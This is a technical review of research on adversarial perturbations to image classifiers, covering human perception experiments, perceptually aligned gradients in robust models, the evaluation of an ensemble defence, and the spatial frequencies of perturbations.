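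The flipped control rules out the possibility that any pattern of this strength makes pictures harder to read. But only the upright pattern lines up with the object, so it might cover the details that distinguish a dog from a cat, such as the shape of the muzzle. When Veerabadran and colleagues ran the cat and dog task online without a time limit, people still misclassified 13.5% of the adversarial examples, compared with 8.9% of the controls. They accept that hidden detail may explain part of the original effect. The two-way choice also limits the experiment, since someone who mistook an altered dog for a fox still had to answer "dog" or "cat".

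Elsayed and colleagues ran a better test of whether a perturbation conveys a particular class. They took photographs that belonged to neither class, such as an aeroplane, and perturbed them towards "dog" or "cat" with a budget of 40. Participants then had to say which of the two animals they had seen. Hiding parts of an aeroplane shouldn't make it look more like a dog than a cat, so a bias towards the target class would suggest that the perturbation conveys that class. For all three pairs of classes, participants chose the target class more than half the time. The bias was significant among quick answers but not among slow ones.

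Elsayed and colleagues looked through the pictures and noticed that the perturbations weakened some edges of the object, strengthened others, altered textures, and used dark areas, where a small change can be easier to see. The experiment didn't test which of these changes misled people. With unlimited time, people generally still named the original object. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback within the brain may protect people who have longer to look, or that perturbations computed on networks without feedback may not transfer to a brain that uses it.

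### Choosing between two versions of a photograph

In their next three experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used smaller budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16. People rarely misname the object at these budgets, so asking them what they see reveals little. Participants instead saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and answered a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" The two versions differed only in their perturbations, so nothing else in the images could favour one over the other.

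The attack targeted six networks together. Because participants used their own screens at home, it also had to keep working when the image was resized, tilted or off-centre. This requirement probably favours broad shapes over patterns that depend on exact pixel positions, so these perturbations aren't typical either.

Experiment 2, with 389 participants, used photographs of the class that participants were asked about. For a photograph of a cat, for example, one version was perturbed to raise the networks' score for "cat" and the other to lower it. Across the four budgets, people picked the raised version about 53% to 55% of the time. The question is easy to understand, and neither answer conflicts with what the photograph shows. But a perturbation might raise the score for "cat" just by sharpening the cat, and people might call a sharper cat more cat-like.

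In Experiment 3, 396 participants compared two versions of a photograph of something other than a cat, such as an omelette. One version had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right. This is a stricter control than flipping the perturbation upside down, because the left and right sides of a photograph are usually more alike than the top and bottom. People chose the version with the unflipped perturbation about 55% to 57% of the time. Sharpening can't make an omelette a better picture of a cat, and the two perturbations are equally strong. However, a perturbation that lines up with the omelette may be more noticeable than its mirror image, so people may have chosen whichever picture looked more distorted. In a separate test, people found the unflipped versions more distorted, although Veerabadran and colleagues report that this didn't explain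 the choices.

Experiment 4 dealt with distortion more directly. Its 389 participants compared two versions of a picture, one perturbed towards a class such as "cat" and the other towards a class such as "truck". Some blocks of trials asked which version was more cat-like, and others asked which was more truck-like. Someone who always picked the more distorted version would choose the one perturbed towards the named class for one question but not the other, averaging 50%. Participants chose the version perturbed towards the named class about 55% to 57% of the time, so their choices depended on the question.

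It is still unclear what participants were responding to. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that it sounds nonsensical to ask which of two omelettes is more cat-like, and that people may interpret the question differently. The choice of classes is also a problem, because all four pairs match an animal with a manufactured object (sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, elephant and clock). A hint of fur or a straight line could be enough for people to choose between cat and truck, even if it didn't look much like either. Dujmović and colleagues found that people's agreement with a network fell sharply when the alternative labels shared visible features with the image. Repeating Experiment 4 with cats and dogs, or trucks and buses, would show whether the same is true here.

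### How small the effect is

With a perturbation budget of 2, participants in Experiment 4 matched the attack on 52% of trials, while a neural network not used to compute the perturbations matched it on 85.3%.

Each participant made 96 choices, excluding attention checks. If these were split equally among the four budgets, each participant made 24 choices at a budget of 2 and on average matched the attack on about 12.5 of them, compared with the 12 expected by chance. The effect is statistically reliable because the 389 participants together made more than 9,000 such choices.

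Veerabadran and colleagues mention inattention as a minor reason for the gap between people and networks, and it can't be much more than that. If people responded as strongly as the network whenever they paid attention and guessed the rest of the time, they would have had to guess on about 94% of trials to reach 52%. But the analysis included only people who had passed checks such as picking the more cat-like of two unaltered pictures, one of a cat and one of a dog.

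People weren't aware of the influence, either. Elsayed and Mozer report that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. They didn't see a cat in the omelette, but the perturbation slightly biased a choice they would otherwise have made at random.

Veerabadran and colleagues found no evidence that a few unusual images produced the effect, or that people responded more to conspicuous perturbations, such as a texture in an empty sky. Images that affected a new network more also tended to affect people more, but the rank correlations were low (0.13 in Experiment 2, 0.29 in Experiment 3 and 0.18 in Experiment 4), so a network's response is a poor guide to which images will sway people.

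### Edges in the perturbation

In Experiment 5, Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations from a convolutional network and a self-attention network. Convolutional networks apply small filters across the image and combine the results step by step. Self-attention networks divide the image into patches and process each patch using information from all the others. The two models had the same training data and nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet (86.3% and 86.6%).

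They first ran a version of Experiment 4 with each kind of perturbation. People matched the attack 51.5% of the time for convolutional perturbations and 52.5% for self-attention ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Then 396 people compared the two kinds directly. Both versions of a photograph were perturbed towards the same class, with a budget of 16, and people chose the one that looked more like that class. They preferred the self-attention version, and the estimated effect was 10 to 13 percentage points, much larger than in the earlier experiments.

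The self-attention perturbations look more structured, with lines that follow the edges of objects in the photograph. Veerabadran and colleagues measured this by smoothing away the fine noise in each perturbation, running an edge detector and counting the edge pixels. Self-attention perturbations had significantly more. People also tended to prefer the version with more edges, though the correlation was only 0.16.

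Experiment 5 lacks the control that made Experiment 4 convincing. Both perturbations targeted the same class, so there was no opposite question to cancel out a general preference. People who simply favoured the picture with clearer lines would have chosen the self-attention version whether the question was about cats or bottles. In Experiment 4, where such a preference does cancel out, the two kinds of perturbation had almost equal effects. Experiment 5 is therefore good evidence that people notice edges in perturbations, but weaker evidence that those edges make an image look more like the target class.

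### Do people and networks respond to the same statistics?

Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to "subtle, higher-order statistics of natural images". Low-order statistics, such as average brightness, contrast and the similarity of neighbouring pixels, describe single pixels or pairs. Higher-order statistics describe arrangements of many pixels, such as a long contour or the parallel strands in a patch of fur.

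People and networks both learn from natural images and may pick up the same regularities, which would explain why they respond to perturbations in the same direction. The argument for this explanation is largely by elimination. Self-attention networks are built quite differently from the visual cortex, but their perturbations bias people at least as much as those from convolutional networks, so a similar structure can't be the main reason for the shared response.

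This is plausible, but none of the experiments isolates higher-order statistics. Mirroring a perturbation preserves its brightness, contrast and mixture of coarse and fine detail, so these properties of the perturbation alone can't explain the result of Experiment 3. But people see the perturbation added to a photograph. A perturbation that lines up with the photograph can systematically raise or lower the contrast of the objects in it, which a mirrored one generally can't. In Experiment 4, perturbations towards "cat" and "truck" might also differ in colour or amount of fine detail. Matching the perturbed photographs on these simpler properties would test the role of higher-order statistics more directly.

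The small effect also limits the conclusion. One way to interpret 52% is that the perturbation determined 4% of people's choices and they guessed the rest. By the same calculation, it determined about 71% of the network's choices. People may therefore respond to only a small part of what the network uses, and the rest of the perturbation could be meaningless to them. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference: people have richer visual experience, use vision for more than classification, perceive scenes in three dimensions and have feedback connections in the visual cortex.

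### Looking for an effect in the brain

People's brains could also register a perturbation that doesn't change their answers. Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks* using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Fourteen people looked at 48 pictures of human faces, animal faces, natural objects and artificial objects, for 300 milliseconds each. They saw every picture unaltered, with random noise, and with a perturbation from each of two attacks, PGD and CW. Both attacks made the network VGG-19 label every picture "gibbon".

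During the scan, people pressed a button when two successive pictures were both animate or both inanimate. They were right 97.5% of the time for unaltered pictures, 97.7% for pictures perturbed with PGD, 96.6% for CW and 99.2% for random noise. These accuracies did not differ significantly.

Han and colleagues compared brains with VGG-19 by measuring how differently each brain area and the network's layers responded to every pair of the 48 pictures. They then checked whether the two sets of differences had a similar pattern. In several visual areas, responses to the adversarial pictures resembled the network's responses to the unaltered pictures, averaged over its layers, while responses to random noise did not. Han and colleagues suggest that early visual areas may represent adversarial perturbations differently, and that a later stage of processing may then correct for them.

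The data are too weak to support much of this. In the same comparison, people's brain responses to the unaltered pictures did not significantly resemble the network's averaged responses to them, although a separate comparison found a resemblance to the network's final layer. Noise is a more likely explanation than a real effect, because it would be strange for a perturbation that disrupts the network to make human brains respond more like it. Han and colleagues also point out that the signal was weak. Each scanner run contained only one version of the pictures, so differences between runs could look like differences between versions.

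The high accuracy doesn't prove much either, because telling animate from inanimate things is easy. A gibbon is also animate, so people would still give the right answer if a perturbation made an animal's face look like a gibbon's. Only the 24 pictures of objects could have revealed a shift towards "gibbon", and the shift would have had to be strong enough to make something like a lamp look animate.

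### Perturbations from robust models

The experiments so far used perturbations from ordinary networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found far stronger effects with robust models, whose perturbations look much more like pictures. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with three adversarially trained versions. Their 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine categories, which included dog, frog, crab and insect.

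Gaziv and colleagues limited the perturbations by their L2 norm, with most tests using limits up to 30 for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. At a limit of 30, untargeted perturbations from the most effective of the robust models made people choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. Targeted perturbations made them choose the intended category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Perturbations from the ordinary network barely affected people's accuracy and didn't steer their choices towards the target. The disruption was similar for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so it didn't depend on brief viewing.

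Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations made with the ordinary network did not steer people's choices at all, while Veerabadran and colleagues found a bias at a budget of 2. Differences between the experiments can explain this. Veerabadran and colleagues' participants compared two versions of one photograph, so the visible object didn't help them choose. When people have to name what is in a single picture, the object outweighs such a slight bias. Veerabadran and colleagues also attacked six networks together, whereas Gaziv and colleagues attacked one at a time.

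An L2 norm of 30 is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 20 steps out of 255, ten times as much as a budget of 2 steps allows. Gaziv and colleagues consider this small because random noise of the same norm doesn't stop people from recognising objects, and because two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart. A perturbation of this size can still add a visible animal. They also tried blending in photographs of the target category, but the blend of about 23% that a budget of 30 allows at a distance of 130 had no effect on people's answers. Perturbations made with robust models therefore suggest an animal much more efficiently than a faint superimposed photograph of one.

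Other starting pictures also worked. People chose the intended category 55% of the time with arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media, and 70% of the time with random static, although some categories often looked unconvincing. Dujmović and colleagues had found that people couldn't identify objects in static altered by attacks on ordinary networks. Static evidently doesn't always hide a perturbation, so the kind of network and the strength of the attack probably affected their results too.

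When most people see a cat in a perturbed picture, it is debatable whether the picture is an adversarial example. If they see a cat however long they look, the picture arguably shows a cat, and a network that labels it "cat" hasn't made a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues, by contrast, could say that they had fooled people because, with more time, people generally still saw the original object. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that, under common attacks, images that mislead leading networks often mislead people as well. Counting every such image as an error makes the networks look less robust than they are.

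Gaziv and colleagues found that a perturbation had to be about twice as large to mislead people as often as it misled a second robust network. They interpret this as evidence that adversarial training has closed much of the gap between networks and people. Later work has extended this approach. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, by Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), cites experiments in which images optimised on robust models altered activity in the visual cortex of monkeys. In one of these, a 2026 study, robust models gave stronger control than ordinary ones. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) uses images near the boundaries between a network's categories to reveal and manipulate differences between people.

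Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust models categorise images as people do. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each labelled differently by two robust models, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four models agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. A person's answer matched the majority choice of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

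The two models compared on each picture always disagreed about it, so a person who agreed with one contradicted the other. The average score over the four models therefore had to be 50%. One model could still have matched people much better than the others, and none did, but scores near 50% don't show how well robust models match people in general.

A better indication comes from 17 other robust models, which Reznik and colleagues tested on the same pictures but hadn't used to make them. These models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of the 17 didn't match people significantly better than the less robust ones. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) similarly reports only a weak average correlation between robustness and similarity to human vision across a large set of models, although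 some measures of similarity predict robustness well.

These results are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues. Adversarial training controls how a model responds to small changes to its training photographs, but the generated pictures can lie far from any of them. A robust model can therefore be used to find changes that make people see a different animal, even if it classifies many pictures far from its training photographs differently than people do.

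## Why do perturbations against adversarially trained models look like pictures?

Gaziv and colleagues computed perturbations against robust models that had only learned to label photographs, yet the perturbations often made people see a different animal.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained ordinary and robust networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a simplified ImageNet with broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. They displayed each network's input gradient as a picture. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients followed the edges of the object in the image. Tsipras and colleagues rescaled the values and clipped the extremes but did no smoothing or averaging, so the difference doesn't come from how they displayed the gradients.

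They then ran PGD with a much larger budget than in training. The result looked like a noisy version of the original photograph for an ordinary network, but often looked like a picture of another class for a robust one. For the robust network, a gradual blend from the original to the altered picture also looked like a plausible transformation.

Researchers call both effects "perceptually aligned gradients", a term that Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) introduced in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* The large perturbations are more informative. A gradient that follows the edges of a dog may get its shape from the photograph, but if an attack adds a bird where there was none, the bird's features must come from the network.

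### Generating an image with a classifier

If following the gradient adds features of a class, a robust classifier can serve as an image generator. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, tried this with an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each class $y$, they computed the mean $\mu_y$ and covariance $\Sigma_y$ of the training photographs, which record the typical colours and how pixels vary together. They drew a random seed image $x_0$ from the normal distribution with these values and then ran a targeted attack on it:

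$$x = \underset{\|x' - x_0\|_2 \le \epsilon}{\arg\min}\; L(x', y), \qquad x_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_y, \Sigma_y)$$

For ImageNet, the attack took 60 steps with an L2 budget of 40 on the 0 to 1 scale, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 26 levels out of 255. The network was trained with a budget of 3, or about 2 levels, so its behaviour under tiny changes carried over to changes about 13 times as large.

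The results look like imperfect photographs of the chosen class. Santurkar and colleagues measured them with the Inception Score, which rises when a separate network labels the pictures confidently and the labels vary. The pictures scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. But they scored 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4 on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and where lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues explain the mismatch by noting that their pictures are adversarial examples, which can transfer to the scoring network and raise its confidence.

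The classifier behind these pictures labelled only 45% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so a classifier can produce recognisable features without being very accurate. The features also depend on what the classifier has learned. Santurkar and colleagues trained a robust classifier to tell horses from zebras under an L-infinity budget. It apparently associated horses with blue sky, and using it to turn a zebra into a horse didn't work as expected. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports that a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step, produces better pictures when guided by a robust classifier's gradients than by an ordinary one's.

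Adversarial training isn't the only way to get these gradients. Kaur and colleagues used randomised smoothing, which averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\,[f(x + \eta)]$$

One study trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with added noise, smoothed it with a $\sigma$ of 0.5, and ran targeted attacks with an L2 budget of 40. Each attack step used the average of the gradients from 20 noisy copies. The altered photographs resembled the target class, although one made for "solar dish" contained several overlapping dishes. The attack tended to produce one coherent object when more noise was used and to scatter features across the picture when less was used.

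Averaging gradients over noisy copies resembles the procedure of Menn and colleagues, so some of the improvement may come from cancelling noise in the gradient. The training probably matters too, because noise with a standard deviation of half the pixel range hides most fine detail, so the network must rely on larger shapes to label the pictures.

Tsipras and colleagues attribute the effect to the features that robust training discards. In their example, one strong feature, always +1 or −1, matches the label 95% of the time, and many others are weakly correlated with it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the correct label and a standard deviation of 1. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that uses it is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 toward the wrong label reverses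 the average, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. The same shift can't turn +1 into −1, so a robust classifier has to rely on the strong feature, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

If the static consists of many faint features, this would explain why it disappears from the gradient, but not why the remaining features look like parts of objects. Tsipras and colleagues argue that people also ignore small pixel changes, so a network trained to ignore them will use features more like the ones people use. Two other explanations address more directly how the gradient is arranged across the pixels.

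### The size of the gradient

Adversarial training penalises large gradients. To a first approximation, the worst loss that an attacker can cause within an L2 budget is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \epsilon\, \|\nabla_x L\|_2$$

so training on the worst case lowers the ordinary loss and the length of the gradient together.

Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same value $v$, and a linear score has one weight for each. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (3, −1) all give a score of $2v$, so ordinary training gives no reason to prefer any of them. Their squared lengths are 4, 2 and 10, so a penalty on length favours spreading the weight evenly. The penalty is largest for (3, −1), whose opposite signs on neighbouring pixels look like static when displayed.

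With an L-infinity budget, the worst case depends on the sum of the absolute weights instead. That sum is 2 for both (2, 0) and (1, 1), and 4 for (3, −1). L-infinity training still discourages opposite signs, but at this level of approximation it does not encourage spreading the weight.

If small gradients are the cause, penalising their size directly should also make them easier to interpret. Ross and Doshi-Velez, cited by Tsipras and colleagues, applied such a penalty to networks that recognise digits and characters. The gradients did become easier for people to interpret, and targeted adversarial examples resembled the target class.

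Real neighbouring pixels are similar but not identical, so the penalty has to be weighed against useful information in their differences. A linear model trained with squared error shows how this works. Along a direction in which the training images have variance $s$, a penalty of strength $\lambda$ multiplies the weight by $s/(s+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a direction with a variance of 1 keeps 91% of its weight, while one with a variance of 0.01 keeps only 9%. Photographs vary a lot in broad shading and little in fine grain, so the penalty mostly removes weight from fine grain. (Deep networks show a related shift in spatial frequency under adversarial training.)

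So training that generally favors small gradients, combined with the regularities of photographs, can produce smooth gradients. But smoothness alone isn't enough to make a gradient look like a recognizable object, such as a bird.

### Changes that leave the set of natural images

Most possible arrangements of pixel values look like static, and only a tiny fraction look like natural photographs. Researchers often picture natural photographs as lying on a thin curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible images. Moving along the surface turns one plausible photograph into another, for example by lengthening a dog's ears, while moving off it adds something no photograph would contain.

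Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, propose that a model's gradients look natural when the model responds less to changes off the manifold than to changes along it. Their first theorem makes this precise for very small random noise. They split the gradient into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it, and prove that

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)]^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+u)-f(x)]^2} = \frac{\|\nabla^{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

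in the limit, where $u$ is the noise and $u_{\text{off}}$ is its perpendicular part. The left side measures how much of the model's response to noise comes from the unnatural part of the noise. The right side measures how much of the gradient is unnatural.

In the example with two equal pixels, the manifold is the line where both values are equal. The weights (1, 1) lie along that line and have no perpendicular part. The weights (2, 0) are the sum of (1, 1) and (1, −1), so half of their squared length is perpendicular. For (3, −1), the share is 80%. Penalising the length of the gradient removes exactly the perpendicular part, because that part contributes nothing to the score of any natural image. The two explanations therefore agree here, since the penalty described in one removes the part of the gradient identified in the other.

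The theorem is close to a restatement, since for tiny changes a model's sensitivity in a direction is its gradient in that direction. It does not explain why robust training, which penalises sensitivity in every direction, should reduce the part of the gradient perpendicular to the manifold more than the part along it. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a model needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell natural images apart, but can lose its sensitivity off the manifold without becoming less accurate on natural images. They predict that training will remove the perpendicular part first, and that accuracy will fall once the penalty begins to reduce the part along the manifold.

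They tested this with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, trained at various strengths with a gradient penalty, randomised smoothing or adversarial training. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. As training became stronger, the networks first became less sensitive to changes off the manifold, while their sensitivity to changes along it stayed about the same. With still stronger training, both sensitivities fell and accuracy dropped steeply.

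Srinivas and colleagues compared the gradients with the directions in which a diffusion model would change an image to make it more typical of its class. The similarity rose with robustness, peaked and then declined. So more robustness doesn't always make gradients easier to interpret, and a model can be robust because it has become insensitive to nearly everything. At the low end of robustness, *MAGIC* (2022) generates images with a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained against only small perturbations to keep its accuracy high.

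A plausible change to a photograph may have nothing to do with its class. It could alter the background, for example. Srinivas and colleagues therefore distinguish the parts of an image that carry information about the label from the parts that don't, and prove that an ideal classifier's gradient contains only the informative parts. To test this, they added a letter "A", unrelated to the label, to MNIST digits. An ordinary network responded less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

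These experiments support the explanation, but the measurements are indirect. An autoencoder may reproduce broad shapes better than fine texture. If so, "off the manifold" would partly mean "fine-grained", and the result would be hard to distinguish from simple smoothing. The similarity measure uses AlexNet's internal responses rather than people's judgements. Srinivas and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved that robust training reduces sensitivity off the manifold.

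### Do aligned gradients make a model robust?

If robust training makes gradients legible, training for legible gradients might make a model robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this without showing the network any adversarial examples. They added a term to the loss that compares the gradient of every class's logit with a target direction $g$:

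$$L_{\text{total}} = L(x, y) + \lambda \sum_{k} \big(1 - \cos(\nabla_x z_k,\; g(x, k))\big)$$

The cosine depends only on direction, so the term doesn't directly reward small gradients. The simplest target was the difference between the training image and one fixed photograph of class $k$. If that photograph shows a cat, following the "cat" gradient moves every picture towards that particular cat.

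A more refined target came from a diffusion model. Such a model can estimate how to make an image more typical of photographs in general, and how to make it more typical of one class. Subtracting the first direction from the second leaves the change that makes the class more probable:

$$\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) - \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

Ganz and colleagues tested the networks on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. One of the networks was a vision transformer that they trained from scratch.

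| Network and training | Unaltered images | L2 attack, budget 0.5 | L-infinity attack, budget 8 out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, aligned with one photograph per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| ResNet-18, aligned with a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training (L2) | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training (L-infinity) | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |
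| Transformer, ordinary | 80.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Transformer, aligned with one photograph per class | 78.1% | 15.5% | 0.2% |
| Transformer, aligned with a diffusion model | 85.8% | 61.0% | 22.1% |
| Transformer, adversarial training (L2) | 72.8% | 43.0% | 8.1% |
| Transformer, adversarial training (L-infinity) | 62.2% | 42.8% | 24.6% |

Training for alignment makes networks more robust, and networks with a larger $\lambda$ had more legible gradients and higher accuracy under attack. Training the transformer with the diffusion targets protected it against L2 attacks better than adversarial training did, and also gave more legible gradients. But this transformer learned from only 50,000 tiny images, so the result is weak evidence about large transformers pretrained on far more data.

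It is less clear that the robustness comes from what the gradients depict. Even the crude target, one fixed photograph per class, raised ResNet-18's accuracy under L2 attack from zero to 46.6%. The difference between two photographs is fairly smooth, and forcing the gradients to be smooth may improve robustness regardless of what they depict. Ganz and colleagues could have tested this by training another network towards smooth patterns that mean nothing to people. The cosine term might also reduce the size of the gradients indirectly, though it doesn't constrain their size directly.

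### Legible perturbations without much robustness

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) made the stronger claim that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look interpretable to people. They called this the "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis". To support it, they built a classifier that receives four versions of each CIFAR image at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. They added noise to each version and slightly changed its position, contrast and colour.

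The classifier also combines predictions from several of its layers, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that an attack on the final layer mostly leaves earlier layers recognising the original object. Their rule for combining predictions, CrossMax, subtracts each layer's highest score, so that no layer can dominate, and then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers. For each class it uses the third-highest result across the layers, so an attacker can't succeed by fooling just one or two of them.

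Attacks on this classifier produced recognisable pictures of the target class, even though it had not been adversarially trained. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported accuracy under AutoAttack of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The pictures seemed to support these figures, because Tsipras and colleagues had already argued that if following the gradient changes an image in a meaningful way, the model's robustness is less likely to come from gradients that merely mislead the attack.

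Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the gradients were misleading the attack after all. They trained the classifier with the released code, which doesn't include the largest models in the original paper, and attacked 100 test images from each dataset. AutoAttack left 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. PGD with 500 steps reduced it to 54.0%, and computing the perturbations on a copy with simple averaging in place of CrossMax reduced it to 32.6%. They then averaged each gradient over many random versions of the input, which brought accuracy down to 27.5%, and further adjustments lowered it to 11.3%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9% to 13.8%. (An earlier version of their report had a bug that allowed perturbations ten times too large, and these are the corrected figures.)

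In their plots, the loss averaged over the classifier's randomness slopes smoothly over long distances but still has small spikes close to the image. An attack with a large budget can follow the long slope and produce a picture of a cat, while one with a small budget gets stuck among the spikes and fails.

Some of the successful small perturbations were also legible, including one that turned "cat" into "dog", but others weren't. ME-Net, an earlier defence, also had interpretable gradients but little robustness. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) proposes evaluating robustness by structural gradient alignment, and any such measure needs to detect cases like these two. The remaining 11% is still more than the 0% that Ganz and colleagues found for an ordinary ResNet-18, so the hypothesis may hold as a weak tendency.

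Fort and Lakshminarayanan also obtained legible perturbations from ordinary pretrained classifiers and from CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a text. They changed the attack instead of the model, building the perturbation as a sum of patterns at different resolutions. For example, one value in a 4 by 4 pattern controls a block of 64 pixels in a 32 by 32 picture, so its gradient is the sum of 64 pixel gradients. As with blurring, summing cancels much of the noise that differs from pixel to pixel.

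This attack produces human-interpretable images without any robust training. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) also presents generated images in a range of subjects and styles as evidence of "hidden generative capabilities" in discriminative models, which are trained to recognise images rather than make them. In some earlier work, CLIP only guided a separate image generator, which could have supplied much of the pictures' realism. Changing the pixels directly avoids this problem, although building the perturbation from several resolutions still favours broad, natural-looking shapes.

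Legibility therefore doesn't require robustness. A picture shows only the perturbation that a particular attack found, while robustness depends on every perturbation within the budget. In the two-pixel example, suppose a model has the weights (3, −1) and an attacker must change both pixels by the same amount. Raising both by 1 adds 2 to the score, and the perturbation looks smooth. But the model is still more sensitive to static, because raising the first pixel by 1 and lowering the second by 1 adds 4. A multi-resolution attack can likewise bring out the smooth part of an ordinary model's gradient without removing the noisy part that makes the model easy to fool. Ganz and colleagues instead trained the whole gradient to point in a legible direction, which reduces the noisy part's share. This may be why their networks became more robust.

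## Which spatial frequencies do perturbations use?

Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness or colour varies across an image. It is low in the gentle shading of a sky and high in the grain of static. Measurements contradict what many researchers had assumed for years, that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise. The measurements also partly contradict one another, mostly because researchers used different datasets, attacks and ways of measuring.

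### Breaking an image into waves

The Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves, which look like soft stripes. Each wave has a spacing, a direction, a strength (its amplitude) and a position (its phase). The discrete cosine transform, or DCT, does much the same using only cosine waves, and JPEG compression relies on it. For a row of $N$ pixel values $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$, the strength of wave number $k$ is

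$$g_k = \lambda_k \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \cos\frac{(2n+1)k\pi}{2N}$$

where $\lambda_k$ is a constant that keeps the total energy the same. For $k = 0$ the cosine is 1 everywhere, so $g_0$ measures the average brightness of the row. In a row of eight pixels, the wave for $k = 1$ fades from light at one end to dark at the other, while the wave for $k = 7$ switches between light and dark at every pixel. For a whole picture, the transform runs along the rows and then down the columns. The energy at a frequency is the square of its strength, and the energies of a perturbation add up to its squared L2 norm.

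Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) describes their amplitude as falling with frequency according to a power law. Under a common approximation, amplitude is inversely proportional to frequency, so a wave that repeats 100 times across the picture has a hundredth of the amplitude and a ten-thousandth of the energy of a wave that spans it once.

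Random static has the same energy at every frequency, on average, but it can look high-frequency in a graph that adds up the energy of all waves of similar spacing. There are many more distinct waves with fine spacing than with broad spacing, so the total rises with frequency. Among waves of up to 112 cycles per image in a picture 224 pixels wide, those between 56 and 112 cycles hold 75% of the static's energy, and those below 3.5 cycles hold 0.1%.

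Measuring a perturbation relative to the photograph has a similar effect. In percentage terms, static changes the photograph's weak 100-cycle waves about 100 times as much as its strong 1-cycle waves. A perturbation can therefore look high-frequency by either measure without favouring high frequencies.

### The high-frequency view

An early paper on attacks, *Guessing Smart* (2018), remarked that most existing methods produced high-frequency perturbations and that the leading defences filtered them out. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) suggested that this happens because training encourages networks to use fine detail that can help predict the label even though people barely notice it, and an attacker can then alter that detail.

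One study split CIFAR-10 pictures into a low-frequency part, which looked almost identical to the original, and a high-frequency part, which people could barely recognize. It showed eight pictures where a ResNet-18 labelled the original and the high-frequency part correctly but the low-frequency part wrongly. The fine detail in these pictures is a perturbation, since removing it changes the network's answer but not a person's. If the perturbation budget is larger than this detail, the network can't be both accurate and robust on that picture. The argument is sound, but it doesn't cover smaller budgets, and eight selected pictures can't show how common such cases are.

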